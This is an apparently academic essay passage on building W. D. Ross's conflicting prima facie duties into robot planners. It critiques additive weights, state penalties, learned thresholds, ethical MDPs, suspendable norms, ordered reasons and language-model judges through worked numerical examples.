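Even with good scores, scaled weights rely on the assumption that the contributions of different duties add up. Kagan (1988) challenged this assumption in *The additive fallacy*. *Exploring Alternatives to the Simple Model* (2011) describes his target as a model in which moral factors combine like weights on a scale, and reports that he saw two ways to avoid it. One is to deny additivity, the assumption that the sum of the contributions settles an act's moral status. The other is to deny atomism, the assumption that no factor can change the weight or direction of another.

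*The Significance of Value Additivity* connects the assumption with a common style of reasoning that Kagan called the contrast argument. In James Rachels's famous example, one man drowns his young cousin for an inheritance. Another plans to do the same, but the boy slips, hits his head and drowns while the man watches. The two men seem equally bad, and Rachels concluded that killing is not in itself worse than letting die. This follows if contributions add up, because any extra weight for killing would make the first man worse. Otherwise, the difference between killing and letting die could disappear in this pair of cases and still matter in others.

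A developer who works out the ratio between two penalties from one comparison and then uses it everywhere relies on the same assumption. On an ordinary afternoon, people may think crowding a reader is three times as bad as making noise, but they may not think so during an examination.

Geoff Keeling's *A dilemma for reasons additivity* gives cases that no fixed weights can fit, including one from John Horty. Heat and rain are each a reason not to go for a run, but together they are a weaker reason, because rain makes the heat easier to bear. Suppose that one should skip the run in heat alone or rain alone, but go when it is both hot and rainy. Let h be the penalty for running in heat, r for running in rain and k for skipping the run. These verdicts require h > k, r > k and h + r < k. This is impossible when penalties are positive, because h + r is then greater than h, which is already greater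 than k.

Keeling notes that defenders of additivity can reply that discomfort, rather than heat or rain, is the real reason against running, and that a single penalty for discomfort fits all the cases. This reply works well here and is consistent with Knox and colleagues' advice to measure outcomes. It is less convincing where nobody can name the underlying quantity. If a lie makes a broken promise worse, for example, there may be no single quantity, like discomfort, that both produce.

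Keeling's dilemma concerns two reasons that may each be sufficient alone or sufficient only together. In his model, a factor scores 1 if it is present and −1 if it is absent, and one ought to act when the weighted sum passes zero. Two equal reasons cancel when only one is present, so the verdict then depends on whether a sum of exactly zero is enough. Either answer fits one kind of case and excludes the other. Penalties avoid this version of the problem because acting and not acting each have their own penalty. If two reasons for acting each add 3 to the penalty for not acting, either is enough when acting has a penalty of 2, and both are necessary when it has a penalty of 4.

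### Considerations that change force or direction

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, Jonathan Dancy rejects atomism and defends holism, the view that a reason in one case may be no reason in another, or a reason on the opposite side. That an act would be against the law usually counts against it, but may count in favour when the act is a protest against that law. Wiping someone's brow is considerate, but this gives nobody a reason to wipe the brow of a torturer at work. Dancy accepts Ross's idea that many different features matter, but denies that each must count the same way every time.

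The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weighing Reasons* sorts these effects into conditions, which determine whether a reason applies at all, and modifiers, which make it stronger or weaker, and the planner can represent both.

| Effect | Example | Change in the planner |
|---|---|---|
| Disabler | Someone extracted the promise by force | Leave the broken promise off the list of neglected duties |
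| Enabler | The creature in danger is sentient | Put the failure to help it on the list |
| Amplifier | Nobody else is there to help | Raise the penalty for not helping |
| Attenuator | The person caused the trouble themselves | Lower the penalty for not helping |

Reasons that change direction are harder to represent, because no penalty is negative. That someone would enjoy something is normally a reason to help them do it, but not if they enjoy humiliating people. A developer could say that helping the bully neglects non-maleficence. The planner would then avoid helping, as Dancy wants, but it would do so because another duty applied, rather than because beneficence had changed direction, as his explanation requires.

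Ross's defenders can give the same reply to many of Dancy's cases. For Ross, lying is wrong because of more basic duties, since it normally harms someone and breaks an implicit promise to speak truthfully. McNaughton discusses Cheat, a card game in which players have to lie. There seems to be no reason against lying in the game, because the players have cancelled that promise and their lies hurt nobody. The basic duties keep the same weight throughout, and the force of "do not lie" seems to vary only because those duties don't apply in the game.

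In another of Pickard-Cambridge's cases, Chuck promises to replace a string on Peter's violin by the next afternoon, but Peter then falls ill and can never play again. Ross held that both of them had taken for granted that the promise would lapse if this happened.

Dancy gives an example aimed at promises themselves, in which someone promises not to keep their next three promises. If they then promise to return a book, it is unclear whether the new promise is a reason to return it or a reason not to. Ross could answer that it is both, because returning the book keeps one promise and breaks another, which is an ordinary conflict between two promises.

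*Weighing Reasons* explains a puzzle by Frances Kamm that also seems to require weights that change. You have promised to meet a friend at a café, and on the way you see a child in a burning building. You can stand and watch, save the child and suffer severe burns, or keep your promise. Watching seems permissible if the only alternative is the painful rescue, but wrong if you could keep your promise instead, even though the promise matters much less than the child's life. Some philosophers conclude that the reason for watching has a different weight against each alternative.

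Fixed penalties can explain this part of the puzzle. Suppose the penalty is 100 for leaving the child, 25 for breaking the promise and 500 for the burns. Watching then totals 125, because it neglects both the child and the friend, while keeping the promise totals 100. Without the promise, the only options are watching, at 100, and the rescue, at 500. However, these penalties make the heroic rescue the worst of the three original options, at 525, although most people would admire it. Josh Gert's solution is to give a reason two weights, one for how well it makes an act permissible and one for how well it makes an act required. Avoiding the burns might have weights of 500 and 5, which a single penalty cannot express.

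Dancy also discusses the attempt to rescue a principle by adding exceptions. "One promised" becomes "one promised, and the act is not immoral", then "and nobody forced the promise", and so on. He objects that the expanded formula is no longer a reason for acting. The absence of force is not itself a reason to return a book; it only allows the promise to be one. A planner needs only the conditions for applying a penalty, so this distinction does not affect it. Developers should worry instead about Dancy's observation that the list of exceptions has no obvious end.

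### State penalties

If penalties can vary freely with the state, they can match all the verdicts so far, including those on the wedding, the miser, and heat and rain. To show this, we can assign each state any total penalty, zero or positive. Wherever the total is positive, we list at least one duty as neglected and divide the total equally among the listed duties. The planner then applies exactly the total we chose.

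But a free table can fit any ranking of states, whereas two verdicts were enough to refute flat weights. A good fit is therefore no evidence that the table's penalties capture Ross's theory. The table could equally represent ideal utilitarianism, or a morality in which promises bind only on certain days of the week. It records that missing the wedding is worse than missing the coffee, but not the reason.

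The planner's behaviour also does not show which theory of weight is true. *Weighing Reasons* reports that perhaps the most widely accepted argument for holism concerns special relationships. A parent may save their own child instead of two others, and holists say this is because the relationship amplifies the reason to save the child. Ross would say that being someone's parent creates a further prima facie duty. If losing a stranger has a penalty of 1, the holist can raise the penalty for losing the parent's own child to 3, and Ross can reach the same total by adding a second duty with a penalty of 2. Even Ross's admirers disagree about this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Phillips takes the duties of fidelity, reparation and gratitude to intensify a general reason to do good.

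The more practical weakness appears in situations the developer didn't foresee. For example, a thief might pose as a patient and get the delivery robot to promise painkillers. The robot's model records that a promise is pending but not that the person lied, so the robot applies the usual penalty of 5 for a missed deadline, and nothing alerts anyone that the penalty is wrong. Recording whether the recipient lied would double the penalty table from 6,500 entries to 13,000, and the developer couldn't derive the new entries from the old ones.

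In practice, a developer would use a rule, such as "no penalty if the recipient lied", which covers all the new states at once. The rule can also guide the robot in other situations, as long as it depends on features the robot can recognise. But it is the kind of general principle that particularists distrust. Particularism, the most extreme form of holism, holds that reasons depend on context in so many ways that no finite set of principles could describe them all. A particularist can accept a finite table for a finite model, but denies that any rule would fill in the table correctly for every situation that might arise.

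Berker (2007) argues against particularists that the notion of a reason is no longer coherent if no finite account can specify when a feature gives a reason or how reasons combine into an overall duty. Penalties that can vary freely from state to state have a similar problem, because calling part of a total "the penalty for breaking a promise" is informative only if that part varies in some regular way.

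### Whether some duties weigh more in general

Ross thought that some duties, such as non-maleficence, are generally more stringent than others. McNaughton argues that much of what Ross said on this point doesn't require a ranking of duties. For example, Ross said that we should not in general kill one person to keep another alive. The life lost and the life saved roughly cancel out, so beneficence favours neither option, and non-maleficence decides the matter however little it weighs.

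The explanation depends on counting the death twice, once as a bad result and once as a harm someone inflicted. A developer who counts injuries only under non-maleficence has to make one penalty cover both. If the penalty for leaving someone on the floor is 20, the penalty for knocking someone to the floor should be higher.

Ross wrote that benevolence takes priority over a promise only when the good is very great and the promise "comparatively trivial", which is harder to explain without a ranking. McNaughton distinguishes two readings. On the first, the promise is trivial compared with the good at stake, and scaled weights express this well. On the second, it is trivial compared with other promises, and no amount of good could justify breaking a really solemn one. No finite weight can express the second reading if the good has no upper limit. McNaughton finds this reading unattractive for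 promises but more plausible for grave harms, such as killing an innocent child. If it applied to those harms, Ross's theory would contain something close to an absolute prohibition.

McNaughton allowed this sense of "weightier" in a draft of the article, but he seems to have been more sceptical in the published version. Robinson (2010), in *Are Some Prima Facie Duties More Binding than Others?*, reports that the published version concludes there appears to be no coherent way to understand the claim that fits the rest of Ross's theory. Robinson offers an alternative that he thinks is both coherent and faithful to Ross. In a footnote, he also suggests another way to understand "comparatively trivial". A promise might be trivial compared with some good if the person it was made to, being reasonable, would condone breaking it for that good.

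This suggestion would suit a developer, because it replaces an abstract comparison with a question people can answer. The neighbour would surely forgive a missed coffee, but the brother might well not forgive a missed wedding. The suggestion also gives the right result in a case Ross used against Pickard-Cambridge. A dying man entrusts his property to a friend, who promises to pass it to a certain heir. Nobody else knows about the promise, and another person could make better use of the property. Ross thought it would be outrageous to give the property to the other person, and the dying man would hardly have condoned it.

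### Learned thresholds

Unlike a finite weight, a threshold can express an absolute priority. In MedEthEx, for example, a patient's fully autonomous refusal of treatment prevails no matter how much harm the patient risks. The thresholds in MedEthEx's rule never change, but the rule is still sensitive to circumstances because different clauses apply in different cases.

Thresholds can also distinguish the coffee case from the wedding case. With the same scores as before, helping the stranger in the coffee case has differentials of −1 on fidelity and +2 on beneficence. Keeping the promise in the wedding case has differentials of +3 and −2. The Andersons' method could produce two clauses from these cases. The first requires at least −2 on fidelity and −1 on beneficence, and the second requires at least 2 on fidelity. If the woman's promise is moderately serious, with a score of 2, helping the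 stranger meets the first clause and keeping the promise meets the second. Each action then counts as preferable to the other, as in GenEth's hay bale case.

Fraud is harder to represent with thresholds. A differential compares two actions, but the fact that the miser lied is the same whether or not Richard pays. If an ethicist entered the lie as a separate feature of the situation, its differential would always be 0 and no clause could depend on it. The ethicist could instead score the void promise 0 on fidelity, but that means judging that the fraud voids the promise before the program begins. Or the ethicist could describe paying as "rewarding a cheat", which makes the fraud a reason against paying, but a solemn enough promise might outweigh that reason and still bind Richard to pay the miser.

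Thresholds may also be wrong outside the cases that produced them. MedEthEx accepts the religious patient's refusal of an antibiotic partly because the decision concerns only his own body. If his infection could spread through the ward, the autonomy differential would still be 3, and the program would still accept the refusal. Another verdict from the ethicist might not correct this, because the harm scale stops at "severe", so danger to one patient and danger to twenty could have the same score. The ethicist would have to extend the scale or add a new feature.

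The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defends Ross with a related objection to John Rawls. Rawls ranked his principles to avoid weighing them, so basic rights always come before a fairer distribution of benefits. But this strict ranking forbids even a trivial violation of someone's rights for the sake of a massive benefit to the worst off, which is a serious drawback even if the ranking makes the theory more systematic. A learned clause that makes one duty decisive has the same weakness wherever the cases are more varied than the ethicist expected.

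### Whether Ross needs a decision procedure

The Andersons regard Ross's silence about how to resolve conflicts between duties as a defect, and they think a principle learned from ethicists' verdicts repairs it. Ross would not have seen it as a defect. McNaughton and Rawling (2011) explain in *Deontological ethics* that he denied there is an algorithm for finding the most stringent duty. One can only think about the possible acts and the reasons for each. Ross called this judgement highly fallible but "the only guide we have to our duty".

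Besides the difficulty of finding a rule, Ross thought that an act's rightness depends on its whole nature, so no act is right simply because it fits some general description. A triangle with two equal sides has two equal angles whatever else is true of it, but an act that keeps a promise may also have other features that make it wrong. Ross also said that it matters more for a theory to fit the facts than to be simple. So if the weight of duties varies without a rule, a theory would be worse for supplying one.

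The Andersons' strongest point is that unguided judgement lets people excuse what they wanted to do anyway. Dancy accepts that special pleading is a worry for particularists, because someone can always find a difference between their own act and a plain duty. A company could use state penalties in the same way, lowering the penalty for a broken promise in just those states where keeping promises takes the most time and calling this sensitivity to circumstances. A short rule that applies everywhere would make such an exception much easier to notice.

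A robot also can't use the kind of judgement Ross had in mind unless someone has built a substitute for it. This means a programmer needs a rule, but it doesn't show that a correct rule exists. Evidence could partly settle whether a learned principle fills a gap in Ross's theory or only stores past verdicts.

One could test Ross's view that nobody can state general rules by watching how the rule grows as ethicists add cases. His view would look wrong for a domain if new cases there soon stopped requiring new features, wider scales or new clauses. If the additions never slowed down, he and Dancy would look right. The published examples are too small to settle the question. MedEthEx's rule covered its whole dilemma after four verdicts, which is encouraging for the Andersons, but the dilemma is very narrow. GenEth needed almost as many clauses as it had driving cases.

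The verdicts on new cases should also come from ethicists who had no part in training the program. The Andersons' Ethical Turing Test gives only weak evidence of this kind because it mostly used training cases.

A third test would have one group of ethicists score how far each action violates each duty, without saying which action is right, and another group give verdicts without seeing the scores. If a short rule could still predict the verdicts from the scores, the intensities would be measuring something real, and the rule would replace some of the perception that Ross relied on. If the rule worked only when the same person supplied both, the scores would still depend on that person's perception of which action was right.

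## Other ways to build conflicting duties into a planner

Suppose a hospital robot has promised to deliver a parcel by noon and finds someone who has fallen. If the parcel contains stationery, the robot should stop and help. If it contains blood for an operation that has already begun, the robot should probably keep going. The single penalty limit can represent both judgments, but the developer has to express every duty in the same unit and choose how much violation to tolerate, and the planner may use all of that tolerance to save time. Other designs avoid some of these steps and resolve the conflict differently.

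### Norms that the robot can suspend at a cost

*Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2017) describes an older method that also uses numbers. It gives each norm a fixed weight and writes it as a formula in linear temporal logic, which can express conditions such as "always" and "until". A small automaton for each norm tracks whether the robot is complying, much like the promise record described earlier. At every step, the robot may suspend any norm, in which case that norm's automaton ignores the step and the robot incurs a cost equal to the norm's weight. The planner looks for the policy with the lowest expected discounted cost.

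Kasenberg and Scheutz tried this on a simulated vacuum cleaner with up to four norms. The vacuum cleaner should keep the rooms clean (weight 1), not talk to people who are talking (5), avoid damage to itself (200), and not injure people or let them be injured (40,000). They used a discount factor of 0.99.

| Situation | What the robot does | Cost | Cost of the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| A puddle would damage the robot but dries up by itself | Waits three steps | 2.97 | 200 for vacuuming it up |
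| Broken glass lies on the floor, and the robot cannot warn anyone | Vacuums it up | 200 | At least 5,001 for leaving it even one step |
| The same, but the robot can warn a person who may be on the phone | Interrupts, then leaves the glass | 103.96 | 200 for vacuuming it up |

These decisions seem sensible, but the last one depends heavily on the discount factor. Leaving the floor dirty forever contributes 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 of the 103.96 total. With a discount factor of 0.995, the total would be about 204, and the robot should vacuum up the glass and damage itself instead. Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledge that it is debatable whether later violations should count for less.

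Each norm's weight is fixed, but its formula can specify when the norm applies. For example, the norm against interrupting applies only while someone is talking. For the hospital robot, a developer could write one norm for ordinary deliveries and another with a larger weight for blood. However, computing time grows exponentially with the number of norms, because the robot can keep or suspend each norm at every step. Four norms give 16 versions of each action, and twenty give more than a million.

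Svegliato and colleagues objected that Kasenberg and Scheutz's method weighs the task against the norms. That is true of the vacuum cleaner example, where the task is itself one of the norms. But the method also allows a separate reward for the task, which is used only to choose among actions that minimise the cost of violations. The robot then has no tolerance for violations to use up, and it never neglects a duty to save time.

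### Ethical MDPs

*Processus de décision markoviens éthiques* (Stojanovski, Bourdache and colleagues, 2023) introduced ethical MDPs, which don't use weights. The developer lists moral values and marks each as positive, such as generosity, or negative, such as greed. Each transition promotes a value, demotes it or does neither. Promoting a positive value causes good, and promoting a negative one causes harm. Demoting a value prevents or undoes that good or harm. The planner first finds the policies that do best on harm, then chooses the ones among them that do best on good, and uses the task reward only to break ties.

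*Ethical Markov Decision Processes with Moral Worth as Rewards* (Stojanovski, Bourdache and colleagues, 2024) compares three policies to illustrate this. The harm score is the harm caused minus (1 − ε) times the harm repaired, where ε is between 0 and 1. The table uses ε = 0.1 and ignores discounting.

| Policy | Good caused | Harm caused | Harm repaired | Harm score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
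| Green | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.1 |
| Red | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The planner chooses blue, although red does the most good. Without ε, blue and green would tie, and an agent could cause harm freely as long as it repaired it later. Stojanovski and colleagues intend the formula to favour the policy that causes the least harm, but it doesn't always do so. A policy that caused three harms and repaired them all would score 0.3 and beat blue.

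Stojanovski and colleagues define each prima facie duty as a set of state-action pairs. The robot neglects a duty if the duty requires an action in the current state and the robot does something else. Each neglect counts as one harm, and nothing the robot does later can repair it, so a developer who wants the robot to make amends has to add reparation as a separate duty. Because duties apply to actions, a robot that sends a parcel properly has done its duty even if someone steals the parcel on the way. Ross's example of the stolen book shows that he disagreed.

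All duties count equally, which makes conflicts hard to settle well. Suppose helping the person on the floor takes three steps, and the promise requires the robot to keep moving at each of them. Helping then neglects fidelity three times, while passing by neglects beneficence once, so the robot passes by. If helping took one step, the two options would tie on harm and the task reward would decide, probably also in favor of passing by. Whether the parcel contains blood or stationery makes no difference in either case.

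The developer can correct this by removing the promise's requirement from states where someone has fallen and the parcel isn't urgent. But then the developer has settled the conflict before planning begins, and the planner no longer records that the robot neglected a promise, whereas Ross thought an outweighed duty still applies. Listing beneficence under several values would make it count for more, but that would reintroduce weights. Stojanovski and colleagues leave ranked values to future work.

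They also say that it makes no difference whether the planner minimises neglected duties or maximises fulfilled ones, but this is true only if the robot can't influence which duties arise. Otherwise, a robot that minimises neglect may choose a route that avoids people who need help, as it may with the penalty encoding.

Stojanovski and colleagues tested the model on their own version of Svegliato and colleagues' simulated city. One duty required normal or high speed in light pedestrian traffic, and the other required low speed in heavy traffic. The second duty reduced the value of the best policy from the starting state by 15.47%, 15.98% and 22.46% on three routes. The first duty did not reduce the value, and adding it to the second did not change these reductions. Since the duties apply in different traffic, they never conflict, so this test, like the original, doesn't show how the model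 handles conflicting duties.

The losses here are not comparable with those in Svegliato and colleagues' simulation. A ban on high speed caused a 25.82% loss on the first route here but a 14.55% loss in theirs, so the rewards or the way of measuring the loss must differ. One of their published requirements also seems to contain a mistake. Forbidding normal and high speed in heavy traffic should have the same effect as requiring low speed there, but the reported loss is 0%. The ban they tested probably covered only normal speed, which a car that always drives at high speed never uses.

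An ethical MDP always has a solution, because some policy must cause the least harm even when every policy neglects a duty. The penalty encoding with an excess limit of 0 also always has a solution, and both approaches can keep the robot from ever setting out.

### Comparing policies by argument

Multi-moral MDPs, a design from 2025, keep moral considerations separate. One consideration might measure welfare in numbers while another records only whether the agent broke a law, without converting one into the other. The planner compares policies by hypothetical retrospection, a procedure from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. For each possible outcome of a decision, it checks whether someone looking back would regret having missed a morally better outcome. Each possible outcome provides an argument for the decision that led to it, and such regret counts as an attack on that argument. The planner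 chooses the option whose arguments best withstand these attacks.

The test case for this design is whether to steal insulin for someone who needs it. In an invented version, an ambulance has a 30% chance of arriving in time, and without it or the stolen insulin the patient will die. By the standard of welfare, someone who waits will regret it with probability 0.7, and by the standard of respect for the law, someone who steals will regret it whatever happens. A planner that added up these probabilities would get 0.7 for waiting and 1 for stealing, so it would wait, leaving the patient with a 70% chance of dying.

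This verdict seems wrong, because a death is much worse than a theft. The simple sum includes how likely regret is but not how serious it is, and comparing seriousness across considerations would require the common unit the design is meant to avoid. The developer could instead rank welfare above the law, but then the ranking settles the conflict. The verdict does vary with circumstances that affect the probabilities. If the ambulance had no chance of arriving, the two options would tie.

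### Reasons in an order of priority

*Acting for the Right Reasons* (Baum, Dargasz and colleagues, 2024) proposes a design that relies on a ranking from the start. The design adds the philosopher John Horty's logic of reasons to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns a policy by trial and error. In this logic, each reason is a rule that links a fact to an obligation.

In their example, a robot delivers parcels across a narrow bridge. If it steps onto a square where someone is standing, it pushes that person into the water. One rule says that if someone is on the bridge, the robot should wait. Another says that if someone is drowning, the robot should rescue them. At each step, the robot works out what it may do:

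1. It finds the rules whose facts hold in the current state.
2. It checks whether any single action is compatible with all the resulting obligations. If so, all of them apply.
3. If not, a higher-ranked rule defeats any lower-ranked rule that conflicts with it.
4. It excludes the actions that don't comply with the remaining obligations, and the learned policy chooses among the rest.

When someone on the bridge blocks the way to a drowning person, the robot follows the higher-ranked rule. If the rules are unranked, it chooses between them at random. The published algorithm repeats this choice at every step, so if the person on the bridge stays still, the chance that the robot has pushed them off grows with each step and reaches 7/8 within three. The drowning person may not survive the delay.

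The robot starts with no rules and learns them from a moral judge. After a wrong action, the judge tells it what it should have done and why. When the judge says it should have rescued someone because they were drowning, the robot adds that rule if it doesn't already have it, then ranks it above every rule it was following at the time. This can create unwarranted rankings. If the robot was also following a rule about keeping quiet, it now ranks rescue above quiet, though the judge never compared them.

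Dargasz (2025) built the first working version in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*. It handles the two obligations separately, with one component that prevents the robot from pushing people off the bridge and another that learns how to carry out rescues. In simulated bridge worlds, the robot learned its reasons and their ranking from the judge's feedback, which came from a program with fixed rules, and its behaviour complied with the obligations it derived. Dargasz also compared it with an agent that learns from separate moral and task rewards and found the results promising, though the experiments revealed limitations.

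### Whether a fixed order repeats the problem of fixed weights

In Baum and colleagues' example, rescuing a drowning person ranks above waiting for the person on the bridge. This may be right in calm water, where the robot can push one person in and then pull both out. In a fast current, the person pushed in might drown, so the robot should probably wait. No ranking of the two rules works in both cases, just as no pair of flat weights worked for both the coffee and the wedding.

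The developer or the judge can solve this similarly, by adding a more specific reason, that someone is on the bridge and the current is fast, and ranking it above the rule about rescue. With enough specific reasons, a fixed order can fit any consistent set of verdicts if the state records the relevant facts. But like penalties that vary freely with the state, such a list gives no guidance when an unforeseen fact matters. Horty also developed a logic in which the priorities can depend on reasons, but Baum and colleagues use the version with a fixed order.

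A fixed order also can't add reasons together, as weights can, so the robot treats five people on the bridge the same as one unless another rule mentions the number. Nor does the order account for how likely an action is to succeed. A rescue with a 1% chance of success outranks waiting, just as a certain rescue does. Dargasz discusses this neglect of consequences and probabilities and suggests that future versions could base priorities on expected outcomes.

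The ranking can even fail to protect the most important duty. Suppose the robot has three possible moves and each of three duties forbids a different one. Any two duties then have a permitted move in common, but no move satisfies all three. Under the published definitions, one duty can defeat another only if the two conflict directly, and here no pair does. The ranking therefore has no effect, and the robot chooses at random which duty to neglect. One time in three, it neglects the highest-ranked one. Further feedback from the judge doesn't help, because that duty already outranks the others. A developer should look for such conflicts before relying on the ranking.

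### Language models as judges

Baum and colleagues intend to use a program of fixed rules as the judge in early versions, and eventually people. A language model could also serve as the judge, since the judge only has to read a description of the situation and the action, then return an obligation and a reason. The model could judge thousands of simulated conflicts before the robot starts work, which would be impractical for a panel of ethicists.

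The main risk is inconsistency, which Baum and colleagues already see as a problem with human judges. Suppose the judge says in one case that the robot should have rescued the drowning person, and in a similar case that it should have waited. Each rule then outranks the other, so under the published definitions each defeats the other and neither applies. The robot may then ignore the drowning person and also push the other one off the bridge. The software would have to check each new verdict against the existing order and reject any that created a loop.

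But a rejected verdict may be correct. If the current was fast in the second case and the robot's model doesn't record currents, the contradiction shows that a fact is missing, as in GenEth. The language model could be asked to name the difference between the cases, and a person could then decide whether to add it to the robot's model.

A developer could instead let a language model settle each conflict as it arises. Its verdicts could then depend on details that no rule mentions, which is closer to the judgement Ross had in mind. However, a planner needs the verdicts in advance to avoid situations where duties conflict, and nobody could inspect them all before the robot started work. It seems safer to have the model propose rules or penalties and have ethicists check them.

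### When the robot cannot observe the whole situation

All these designs assume the robot knows which state it is in, but a real robot may see only a shape on the floor that could be a person or a bag. A partially observable MDP handles this by replacing the state with a belief, which is a probability for each possible state.

The penalty encoding extends to beliefs by weighting each possible state's penalty by its probability. Suppose the shape has a 10% chance of being a person, and the penalties are 20 for leaving a person there and 5 for a late parcel. Passing by has an expected penalty of 0.1 × 20 = 2. If taking a closer look adds a penalty of 1 for the delay, looking and then helping if necessary has an expected penalty of 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.5, so the robot does better to look. This holds whenever the chance of a person is above one in fifteen. A robot that acted only on its best guess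 would treat the shape as a bag and pass by.

The developer should charge the penalty whether or not the robot finds out what it passed, because if only known neglect counted, the robot could reduce its total by not looking. Planning is also much harder, because the linear program needs a finite list of states and there are infinitely many possible beliefs. The planner usually has to approximate, and the developer must then check that the true expected penalty stays within the limit. Svegliato's group took up partial observability in the 2024 paper mentioned earlier, while Stojanovski and colleagues leave it to future work.

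A robot can also be uncertain about ethics itself. Abel, MacGlashan and Littman (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning As a Framework for Ethical Decision Making*, argue that systems of fixed rules cannot reason about conditions that nobody has encoded. They propose an agent that learns what is ethical while acting under partial observability. In the delivery example, the hidden part of the state could be whether patients mind noise more than delay, which would give the robot a reason to ask a nurse before an important decision. But averaging over moral views again requires a common unit for comparing them.

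### Choosing a design

Of these designs, only the penalty limit keeps expected neglect below a number chosen in advance, so it suits a robot whose main problem is risk. Ordered reasons are a better starting point if duties often conflict and ethicists can say which should prevail but not by how much. Suspendable norms are useful when a few duties depend on complicated histories. An ethical MDP makes sense if the duties are about equally important and the task should never justify neglecting one. Arguments are worth considering when the moral considerations can't be measured in the same unit, though the developer may still need to rank them.

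The evidence for all these alternatives is weak. The driving test contained no conflicts between duties, and the researchers supplied the right answers themselves in the vacuum and bridge simulations.

A developer can also combine two designs, using ordered reasons to exclude actions in each state and then a linear program to apply a penalty limit to the actions that remain. The order settles the conflicts that ethicists have judged, and the limit controls risks that the order doesn't cover. When the order requires the robot to neglect a duty, that neglect should carry no penalty. Otherwise, correct actions will use up the robot's violation limit.

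| Design | Form of the trade-off | Sensitivity to context | Guarantee, if the model is correct | What the developer must supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty limit (Svegliato and colleagues) | Sum of penalties under one limit | Penalties can vary with the state | Expected total stays within the tolerance, if any policy can achieve this | Duties, penalties and a tolerance |
| Suspendable norms (Kasenberg and Scheutz) | Sum of fixed weights, one per norm | Formulas can include conditions and history | Lowest expected discounted cost of violations, or close to it | Logical formulas and weights |
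| Ethical MDP (Stojanovski and colleagues) | Equal count of neglected duties, then the task | Required actions can vary with the state | Lowest expected discounted count of neglected duties | Required actions for each duty |
| Multi-moral MDP | Arguments based on possible regret | Verdicts vary with outcomes and their probabilities | Choice of the policy whose arguments hold up best, with no cap on neglect | Separate moral considerations and a way to judge outcomes under each |
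| Ordered reasons (Baum and colleagues) | Higher-ranked reason prevails in a direct conflict | Fixed order, but reasons can be more specific | Each action complies with a consistent set of recognised obligations | Relevant facts, ways to fulfil each obligation, and a judge |
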